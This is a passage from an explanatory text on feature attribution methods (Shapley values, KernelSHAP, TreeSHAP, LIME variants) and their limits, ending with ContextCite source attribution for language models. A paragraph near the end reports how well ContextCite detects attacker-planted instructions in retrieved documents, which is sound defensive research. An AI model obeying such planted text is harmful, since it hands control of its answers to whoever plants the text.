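
Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and S is a set of other features. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each share is one half.

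Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four axioms behind the formula:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole difference between the case and the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two models' scores, a feature's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two models.

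Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four requirements. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a slightly different set. One of their requirements is consistency, which means that a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

Banks can reasonably cite this proof as a reason to prefer Shapley values to weights chosen by trial and error. But the proof applies only once the analyst has defined v(S), and the axioms do not specify what should replace the missing features. They also do not require a feature's Shapley value to predict what happens when that feature alone changes. The refused man's income has a value of 0.4 at both banks, although correcting it would reverse the refusal at only one of them.

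### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations. KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, makes the task manageable by turning it into a weighted linear regression, much like LIME's. It finds the values that minimise

Σ w(S) × ( v(S) − φ₀ − the sum of φᵢ over the features in S )²

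with weights

w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| features from M, and φ₀ is the baseline output.

With four features, these weights are 0.25 for a combination that keeps one or three of them and 0.125 for one that keeps two. A copy that shares only one feature with the applicant therefore counts as much as one that shares three, whereas LIME would give it less weight. Combinations that keep very few or nearly all of the features are the most informative, because they show a feature's effect almost alone or with almost everything else present.

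The formula gives infinite weight to the combination with no features and the one with all of them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that, in practice, the regression must match the model exactly at those two points. For the small loan model, φ₀ must be 0.1 and the total 0.9, so the values for the two features must add up to 0.8. The ordinary linear fit had no such constraint, so its intercept was −0.1 and its prediction for the applicant was 0.7 instead of 0.9.

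The ordinary fit matched the Shapley values, at 0.4 for each feature, only because there were two features. Suppose instead that the model refuses an applicant with probability 0.9 if three problems are all present, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Each problem then has a Shapley value of 0.27, but an equal-weight fit to the eight combinations gives each 0.2. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that replacing LIME's standard weights with the Shapley weights significantly changes how features share credit for nonlinear effects.

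With thirty features, KernelSHAP fits its regression to a random sample of feature combinations, so its values are estimates. Two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different lists.

### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. An analyst who has the trees can calculate SHAP values from their structure instead of from a sampled surrogate. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) presented this method, TreeSHAP, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

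Suppose the small loan model is a tree built from 400 past applicants. The tree first splits them by income. The 200 with adequate income reach an endpoint of 0.1. The tree then splits the other 200 by debt, and 100 of them reach an endpoint of 0.1 and 100 an endpoint of 0.9.

To find v(S), TreeSHAP sends the applicant down the tree. At a question about a feature in S, it follows his answer. At a question about any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of past applicants who took it.

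- With neither feature known, the result is the average over all 400 applicants, which is 0.3.
- With only his income known, he goes to the debt question, where the two branches average 0.5.
- With only his debt known, half the weight goes to the 0.1 endpoint for adequate income and half to the 0.9 endpoint, which again gives 0.5.
- With both known, the result is 0.9.

Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Debt also has a value of 0.3, and the two together account for the rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

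An older method, named after its author, Saabas, goes down the tree only once and credits each question with the change it produces. Here it would give income 0.2 and debt 0.4, only because the question about debt comes second. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this method can lower a feature's score when the model is changed to rely on that feature more.

They also asked 34 people to divide a rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough, in a decision tree where only the combination raised the risk. The most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. This is evidence that people find the equal split plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg would distinguish that from evidence that it is faithful to the model.

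TreeSHAP is fast because it tracks all the combinations together as it descends each tree, instead of starting again for each one. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. A later algorithm, *Linear TreeShap* (2022), reduces the work further for deep trees. Someone who can only query the bank's model, such as an outside researcher, does not have the trees, so they have to use a sampling method such as KernelSHAP.

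An exact Shapley value is still one number per feature, so, like the linear fit, it cannot properly show how features act in combination. To address this, Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from the effects it shares with another feature. Compared with the baseline applicant, who has adequate income and modest debt, income and debt each have an effect of zero on their own, and their interaction accounts for the whole 0.8. The refused man would learn what he needs to know from this. However, a model with thirty features has 435 pairs to report, and interactions among three or more features are still not reported.

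### What replaces an absent feature

The Shapley values for the refused man were 0.4 each in one calculation and 0.3 each in another. Both calculations are correct, but they compare him with different people. The table adds one more comparison.

| Baseline | Baseline output | Low income | High debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One applicant with adequate income and modest debt | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
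| One applicant with low income and modest debt | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The 400 past applicants | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The simplest baseline is a single reference applicant. Sarpong and Commey use a similar example to show that changing the reference can cause the explanation to attribute the output entirely to one feature, even though the model and its output stay the same. When the man is compared with other people on low incomes, his debt accounts for the whole refusal. A bank could therefore change the apparent reason for a refusal by choosing a different reference applicant, even if its calculations were correct.

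A marginal baseline keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, fills in the rest from randomly chosen other applicants, and averages the model's outputs. The list in the original loan case, which starts from the average applicant's 8%, could have come from such a baseline. Because this method mixes values from different people, it can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model still scores them, and those scores affect the explanation.

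A conditional baseline fills in only values that plausibly accompany the ones it keeps. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) develops ways to estimate it for KernelSHAP. This baseline avoids impossible applicants but can give credit to a feature the model ignores. For example, a model might refuse people on low incomes with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1, and receive each applicant's postcode but ignore it. Half of all applicants have low incomes, and they all live in one postcode, where nobody else lives. The postcode therefore reveals whether an applicant's income is low. For a low-income applicant, a conditional baseline gives income and postcode a value of 0.2 each, while a marginal baseline gives income 0.4 and postcode zero.

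Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent, and they reasonably treat the choice between them as part of the question being asked. The bank's question is fairly specific, though. If it tells the man why its model refused him, it should not name a postcode that the model did not use. The conditional version is more useful to an examiner who wants to know what information the score carries, since a postcode that stands in for income might also stand in for ethnicity.

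TreeSHAP has two versions that differ in the same way. The interventional version uses a marginal baseline from a chosen set of people. The path-dependent version, used in the worked example, uses the counts stored in the tree to approximate a conditional baseline. This is only an approximation because a feature the tree never uses always receives zero, however strongly it is correlated with one the tree does use. The two versions can give different values for the same applicant when features are correlated, so "calculated with TreeSHAP" is also an incomplete description.

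### Nonlinear surrogates

If a straight line fits badly, one solution is to use a more flexible surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues replace LIME's linear model with one built from hinge functions. A hinge might be zero until debt reaches 40% of income and then rise steadily, which a single weight cannot represent. The surrogate can also multiply hinges to represent debt that matters only when income is low. They also use LEMON's neighbourhood sampling.

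On a credit dataset with 15 features, the typical gap between a surrogate's output and a random forest's predicted probability was 0.320 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.090 for the paper's own method, all at LIME's default width. Across all the paper's tests, its method's errors were about 32% lower than LEMON's.

This accuracy requires a longer explanation. Debt may have several hinges, each with its own threshold, and products that involve other features, instead of a single weight. Shrestha and colleagues add these up into one figure per feature, but this discards the thresholds that made the surrogate accurate. Their formula also counts a hinge's full coefficient even if the hinge is zero at the applicant's level of debt.

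Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree. An ordinary decision tree sends an applicant left or right at a threshold, but a neural one can send the applicant partly each way. They tested it on a neural network with four hidden layers and measured R² on altered copies of each case.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
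| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree was the most faithful of the three surrogates on seven of the eight datasets. The linear surrogate was more faithful on Ames Housing, so extra flexibility does not guarantee a closer fit. An ordinary tree did nearly as well as the neural tree on California Housing, and its rules are easier to follow.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a person can still trace a path through the neural tree, but the path is less definite than in an ordinary tree. At the sharpness they set, a value 0.1 above a threshold initially counts as only about 0.1 on a scale from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). The neural tree's explanations also vary more between runs than the linear surrogate's, with an average similarity of 0.82 compared with 0.98 on a dataset of handwritten digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that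 this variety may help an analyst find the most faithful explanation, but an applicant who receives only one explanation does not benefit from it.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add products of features to KernelSHAP's regression. For the small loan model, with the baseline of adequate income and modest debt, this gives

refusal = 0.1 + 0.8 × (low income) × (high debt)

which is exactly right for all four applicants. PolySHAP then divides each product's coefficient equally among its features and reports 0.4 for income and 0.4 for debt. The method was designed to estimate Shapley values more accurately from a limited number of queries, and in tests it did. But the applicant still receives the same two numbers, and the formula that would have answered his question stays inside the calculation.

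The number of terms also grows quickly. With thirty features, the regression has 465 terms if it includes every pair, and 4,525 if it also includes every group of three. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same values as the version with pairs, without fitting the extra terms, if it always samples a combination together with its opposite, in which the present and absent features swap places.

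For language models, where each word or sentence can be a feature, *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits an ensemble of decision trees to altered versions of one input, then converts the trees into a list of interaction effects. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full conversion, but that is a long explanation for a single output. *Learning to Explain* (2025) instead trains one surrogate on many texts and explains a classification with representative sentences, called prototypes. Prototypes are easier to read than coefficients, but the reader has to judge what a sentence has in common with its prototype. Training also uses word scores from another explanation method, so errors in those scores could carry over to the surrogate.

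Global surrogates involve the same trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write formulas that imitate 32 models of stroke outcomes. It could only query the stroke models. Its formulas had an average R² of 0.976 on later patients, compared with 0.959 for formulas fitted by an analyst. But they typically contained 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, while the analyst's had 42. Each stroke model had only 25 inputs, so a doctor using such a formula to understand one would have to read about five terms per input.

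## Whether a surrogate explanation reflects the model

The formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the stroke models had high fidelity, but this does not show that the formulas used the same features as the models. An explanation's faithfulness is harder to establish than its fidelity, because two models can agree on nearly every case while using different information.

### Matching the outputs with the wrong feature

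Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's debt. It gives a refusal probability of 0.9 if the debt is high and 0.1 otherwise. Half of past applicants had high debt, half had many credit cards, and 99% had both or neither.

An outside analyst has the past scores and card records but no data on debts, and she cannot run the model. Her best surrogate predicts 0.892 for people with many cards and 0.108 for everyone else. Its R² on past applicants is 0.96, but if a refused applicant acted on this explanation and closed his card accounts, his score would stay the same.

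Testing the bank's model on applicants whose cards and debts did not match would reveal the mistake. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the surrogate's R² falls to −0.96, much worse than always predicting the average. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, faced a similar obstacle because they could not query COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. They instead trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels and used LIME to explain the forest. LIME consistently listed race and age among the important features, so they concluded that COMPAS probably uses demographic information. The evidence for this is weak, because if COMPAS used something correlated with race that was missing from their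 data, the forest could have used race as a substitute, just as the analyst's surrogate used credit cards. Their call for further investigation was still reasonable.

### Sources of error in a single explanation

An analyst who can query the model with inputs she chooses can avoid that problem, but her explanation may still be wrong for other reasons.

Because LIME samples randomly, it can explain the same case differently each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight features, which a decision tree divided into six regions. In each region, only three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded its top three features each time. The selected features sometimes differed between runs on the same case.

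More runs would make the list steadier but not necessarily more accurate. LIME tended to select the features that divided the data into regions, and in several regions it selected them in place of the features that determined the label there. Some of these errors could come from the forest rather than LIME, because the forest may have learned the regions imperfectly. For the COMPAS imitation, LIME chose the same features over 50 runs, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a reason to trust the explanation. That consistency rules out sampling noise, but LIME could still have chosen the wrong features every time.

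The width of the neighbourhood can matter more than the number of runs. In one region of the artificial data, LIME missed the three locally important features at its standard width but found them when Zhang and colleagues cut the width to a tenth. Shrestha and colleagues measured how far LIME's predictions were from the model's at six widths. The table shows the typical error in predicted probability for two of their fifteen combinations of dataset and model.

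| Neighbourhood width | Credit data, neural network | Liver patient data, naive Bayes model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 0.449 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.296 |
| 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.088 |
| LIME's default | 0.650 | 0.025 |
| 4.0 | 0.876 | 0.023 |

An error of 0.650 is worse than guessing 0.5 every time, which could not produce an error above 0.5. Narrow neighbourhoods had much lower errors on the credit data, but the widest one had the lowest error on the liver data. An analyst therefore can't pick a safe width in advance and has to measure the error for the model in question. Even a low error at a narrow width may not help the applicant, because it means the surrogate is accurate for tiny changes, and he may want to know what would happen if he paid off half his debt.

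Many of the altered copies also describe people who are rare in reality. In the credit card example, cards and debts don't match for 1% of real applicants, but they don't match for half of an analyst's copies if she sets each feature at random. The bank's training data included few such people, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but the surrogate has to fit those outputs anyway. The sampling method that Shrestha and colleagues use keeps copies close to the original case, but it picks the direction of each change at random, so it can still produce unlikely combinations. Removing every unlikely copy would not be a good solution, because the analyst needs applicants whose cards and debts don't match to tell which feature the model uses.

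Correlated features cause another problem when the bank retrains its model. If debt and cards nearly always agree, a model that relies mainly on debt and one that relies mainly on cards can be about equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking would put debt first for one model and cards first for the other, so it would not be stable. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unordered, which makes it incomplete.

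A bank that retrains its model every year could therefore give similar applicants different reasons in different years, and each list of reasons could be faithful to the model that produced it. Averaging the rankings from many models would make them more stable, but the average might not describe the model behind this man's refusal.

The last source of error is interaction between features, which a list with one number per feature cannot show. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The first row is the case to explain.

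| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 is 1, feature 2 has no effect, so only a change to feature 1 can alter the output. Yet when the baseline is the average of all four outputs, the Shapley value is 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. Feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 when added first and lowers it by 0.25 when added second, so the effects cancel. The calculation is exact, so more samples would not change these values, but a different baseline would. With the third row as the baseline, feature 1 gets −0.5 and feature 2 gets 0, as a reader would expect.

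### When explanation methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same case, and the results often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

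Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

- **Defendants:** For a neural network with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to reverse the other's order.
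- **Loan applicants:** Disagreement was generally stronger than for the defendants, perhaps because there were 20 features instead of seven.
- **News articles:** For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were the same and in the same position.
- **Photographs:** LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

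Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the results to settle, and their KernelSHAP values for the defendants were exact. The methods more likely disagree because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value describes the difference from a baseline. Both can be right and still rank the features differently, so disagreement does not prove that either method has failed. Which feature is "most important" depends on what someone wants to know.

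Practitioners rarely settled disagreements on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it appeared and one of the gradient methods 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

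Choosing the more intuitive explanation selects for plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. Explanations chosen this way are also less useful for finding faults, because a faithful description of a faulty model should look odd.

According to the study's summary, 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or showed no idea how to resolve a disagreement. That figure covers only the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but notably few suggested checking the explanations against the model.

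*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often about them. Analysts would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A developer can also build a model so that its post-hoc explanations look harmless.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

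Suppose the refused man wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help him. Two models both give a refusal probability of 0.9 at his income and 0.1 at the reference applicant's higher income. In one model, the probability falls steadily as income rises, while in the other it rises to 0.95 before falling. If income is the only feature, its Shapley value in both models is 0.8, the full difference in refusal probability between him and the reference applicant. He therefore cannot tell from the Shapley value whether a small raise would help or hurt.

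Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the efficiency axiom described earlier, which makes the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity requires that when a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

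The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich family. Whatever the behaviour near the case, the family includes models that behave that way there and have simple shapes, made of straight segments, elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

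A user then looks at the attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has near the case, such as rising or falling with income. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of recognising the other. Each is measured on the model where the user's rule does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

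Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better result.

The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the family has both. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. People draw such conclusions in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

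The guarantee fails in the worst case, but attributions might still be informative about the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output and which features had a large effect.

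SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the questions concerned small changes, but no method did well on images. How well Integrated Gradients did also depended on the baseline, and nobody could have known in advance which one would work. These results count against using SHAP to advise applicants when the model is a neural network. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test tree ensembles, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

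The theorem does not cover every case. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. A bank could also restrict its model so that more debt never lowers the chance of refusal. The bank would then know the direction of the effect, but from the restriction rather than the attribution.

Anyone who can query the model can test directly whether changing an input changes the output. The bank could enter a higher income for the man it refused, keep everything else the same, and read the new score. Broader questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect whether it responds to small changes in a group of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. The number of queries needed grows exponentially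 with the number of features in the group.

### The dispute over Shapley values

A separate criticism concerns the meaning of Shapley values, even when they are calculated exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) begin with sets of features that guarantee an output. For example, if an applicant's low income and high debt ensure a refusal whatever his other details are, those two features form such a set. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Otherwise, the feature is irrelevant, and changing it is never necessary to change the output.

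They found that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and that a relevant feature can have a value of zero. In the earlier table, feature 1 is relevant but scores zero, and feature 2 is irrelevant but scores 0.25. The first study covered only yes-or-no features, but in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) they extended the work to published decision trees and models built from public datasets. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 11.5% to 33.3% of the tested cases in five other models.

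Defenders of Shapley values usually reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In one case from the meningitis tree, the patient's age and home area together guarantee the diagnosis, as do age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, are irrelevant, yet their absence in this patient has a Shapley value of −0.143, about three times the size of the values for vomiting and home area. A defender could say that the absence of petechiae counts against the diagnosis on average across patients, and that the negative value correctly reflects this.

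Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they cannot see what such a score could mean that would not mislead a decision-maker. They also point out that earlier researchers promoted Shapley values by claiming that a feature with no influence gets zero. That claim holds only if "no influence" means that the feature never matters for any input, which is the condition in the dummy axiom. A feature that is irrelevant for one patient may matter a great deal for others. The mathematics is therefore consistent, but the criticism is right about how people read the results. A doctor who sees petechiae near the top of the list will probably assume that they helped decide this patient's diagnosis.

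How often this happens in practice is less certain. The 768 inputs to the meningitis tree are every possible combination of its nine features, not a sample of patients, and the calculations weight them equally, so rare or impossible patients count as much as common ones. Huang and Marques-Silva respond to the objection that a different baseline might solve the problem by saying that their initial experiments suggest baselines make it worse, but they had not yet published those results. They also argue that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. That holds for the claim that Shapley values always track relevance, but a hospital would still want to know how often the values are misleading for its own patients.

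The critics have since tried to repair the method. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the payoff it divides, so that it depends on whether the known features keep the output the same rather than on the output's average value. In the two-feature example, all the credit then goes to feature 1. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists other alternatives, including some based on measures of voting power. These repairs suit small models with discrete features, such as decision trees, better than large neural networks, where checking which features guarantee an output may take too long.

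### Mistaking the model for the world

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. A reader who wants to know what causes defaults, or even what accompanies them, also has to assume that the model learned the right relationship from the data.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model. One of these, for example, claimed that SHAP had revealed what makes hotel guests satisfied.

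To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with known linear relationships, trained accurate models on it, and compared the explanations with the true effects. The explanations often got even the direction of an effect wrong, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were unrelated to one another and the data included every feature that mattered.

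Part of the reason is that SHAP measures the effect of an applicant's features relative to the average prediction. Suppose each year at the same address lowers the risk of default by 0.4 percentage points and the average applicant has stayed six years. In a linear model that has learned this correctly, the applicant with eleven years gets a SHAP value of −2 points, someone with two years gets +1.6, and someone with six gets zero. An extra year has the same effect for all three, but a researcher who looked at only one person's value could conclude that long residence lowers risk, raises it or has no effect, depending on the person.

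Dividing each value by the person's distance from the average recovers the −0.4 for the first two applicants. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped, as did averaging explanations over several accurate models, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. None of the corrections removed the problem, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. The same caution applies to a loan officer who sees "eleven years at the same address" on a list and wants to advise applicants not to move.

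### Rudin's case for models that need no surrogate

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions, mentioned earlier, has four main steps:

1. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some cases. If it were right about all of them, the designer could use it in place of the model.
2. These errors are hard to accept in a high-stakes decision, because the person affected cannot tell whether the explanation is right in their case. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
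3. Interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. Where many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.
4. Designers should therefore use an interpretable model unless they can show that a black box is necessary.

The first step is strongest against surrogates that people can read. It applies less well to Shapley values, which are not meant to reproduce the model's behavior on other cases, though the examples in the previous sections show that Shapley values can mislead for other reasons. The most disputed step is the claim about accuracy.

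Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate, but their own results on tabular data fit Rudin's opposing claim better. On 200 loan applicants, logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, was 74% accurate, compared with 75% for a random forest, 70% for a neural network and 69% for boosted trees. On the defendant data, all four models scored between 82% and 84%. These datasets are small, though, and a bank with millions of records might gain more from a complex model. Rudin's claim is also much harder to defend for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone.

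A readable model also doesn't guarantee good oversight. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people less able to notice and correct the model's mistakes. Correlated features remain a problem too. If debt and cards nearly always agree, a short formula may use only the cards. Anyone can see this, which is an advantage over a black box, but they may still wrongly conclude that debt is harmless.

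For a loan model with a few dozen meaningful features, Rudin's argument seems right as a default. The bank should at least build an interpretable model and measure any loss in accuracy. If the loss is negligible, the bank has little reason to use a model whose reasons it has to estimate to refuse people loans.

Post-hoc methods are still useful when a black-box model remains in use. TreeSHAP computes exact values for tree ensembles, which avoids sampling noise. Newer versions of LIME and SHAP, such as BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, estimate the uncertainty of each attribution, so an analyst knows when to collect more samples. Neither improvement corrects a poor choice of baseline or reveals interactions between features that are combined into a single attribution score.

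These methods are easiest to justify in debugging, where developers can test the explanation. When LIME showed that the classifier for posts about religion relied on the word "Posting", its developers could delete the message headers, retrain the classifier and see whether the fault had gone. If the explanation had been wrong, they would have lost little time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. A bank that copies this kind of explanation into a refusal letter usually doesn't check it, and the applicant can't check it without access to the model.

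## Tracing an answer to its sources with a surrogate model

The methods that explain a loan refusal also work on a cited answer. An analyst treats each retrieved sentence as a feature, removes sentences at random, and records how the removals change the model's probability of generating a given statement. A surrogate fitted to these records then estimates how much each sentence influenced the statement. Researchers call this context attribution. It could give the clinician evidence about whether the guideline on her screen affected the answer.

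### Support and cause

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement, as an entailment check does, while contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to make it. A faithful citation has to point to a source that did both.

Corroborative and contributive methods can give different results when a model misreads a source. Suppose the guideline says to lower the dose of warfarin, but the tool tells the clinician to lower the dose of fluconazole. A corroborative method may find nothing, because no passage supports the advice. A contributive method should point to the sentence that the model misread, which would help her find the mistake. If the answer instead came from the model's training and five passages happened to support it, a corroborative method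 would list all five, while a contributive method should list none.

### How ContextCite works

ContextCite is a contributive method with six steps:

1. Split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Make shortened copies of the text, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal probability.
3. Give the model each copy with the original question, and calculate the probability that it would write the original statement again, word for word. Any part of the answer that came before the statement stays fixed.
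4. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
6. Read each sentence's weight in that model as its attribution score.

The conversion to log-odds helps because a sum of weights can fall below 0 or above 1, outside the range of a probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 have log-odds of 4 and −4.

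The fit uses lasso, the type of regression LIME uses to keep its lists short. Lasso suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the context contained 98 sentences about Antarctica, and 32 shortened copies of it were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

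Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly an extension of LIME to generated text. It differs mainly in weighting all copies equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. They also tried KernelSHAP's weights, but equal weights identified more influential sentences, especially when there were few copies to learn from.

### How well the scores predict removals

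Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of quality. The top-k log-probability drop tests whether a method has found the most influential sentences:

drop = ln P(statement, given all sentences) − ln P(statement, given all but the k highest-scoring)

If removing the three highest-scoring sentences cuts the probability of the statement from 0.9 to 0.09, the top-3 drop is ln 10, or about 2.3. A larger drop means the method picked more influential sentences.

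The linear datamodeling score tests the rest of the list. The analyst removes random sets of sentences and, for each set, adds up the scores of the remaining sentences to predict how probable the statement will be. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so it is 1 if the predictions put every removal in the right order.

In the main tests, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini answered two sets of questions and summarised one set of news articles. With only 32 shortened copies, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives. One was leave-one-out, which removes each sentence in turn and records the fall in the statement's log-probability. The other three used gradients, similarity of meaning, and attention weights, which show how strongly the model's attention heads connect the statement to each sentence. Attention weights did nearly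 as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also led in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

These results are good evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing a sentence. But both measures define influence as that effect, so neither can reveal cases where removal is a poor test of influence, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) argue in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*.

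ContextCite was also good at finding hidden instructions that attackers had planted in a document to control the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the planted text received the highest score more than 95% of the time. That figure depends mostly on the largest of three tests, in which ContextCite found the planted text in 90 of 91 successful attacks. The rates in the two smaller tests were 90% and 85%. One apparent miss was arguably correct. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent.

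The method can go wrong when one sentence depends on another. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence may receive no sources, because the first stays in place and the model can work out the age from it. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "it" refer to a different drug.

### Two passages that each suffice

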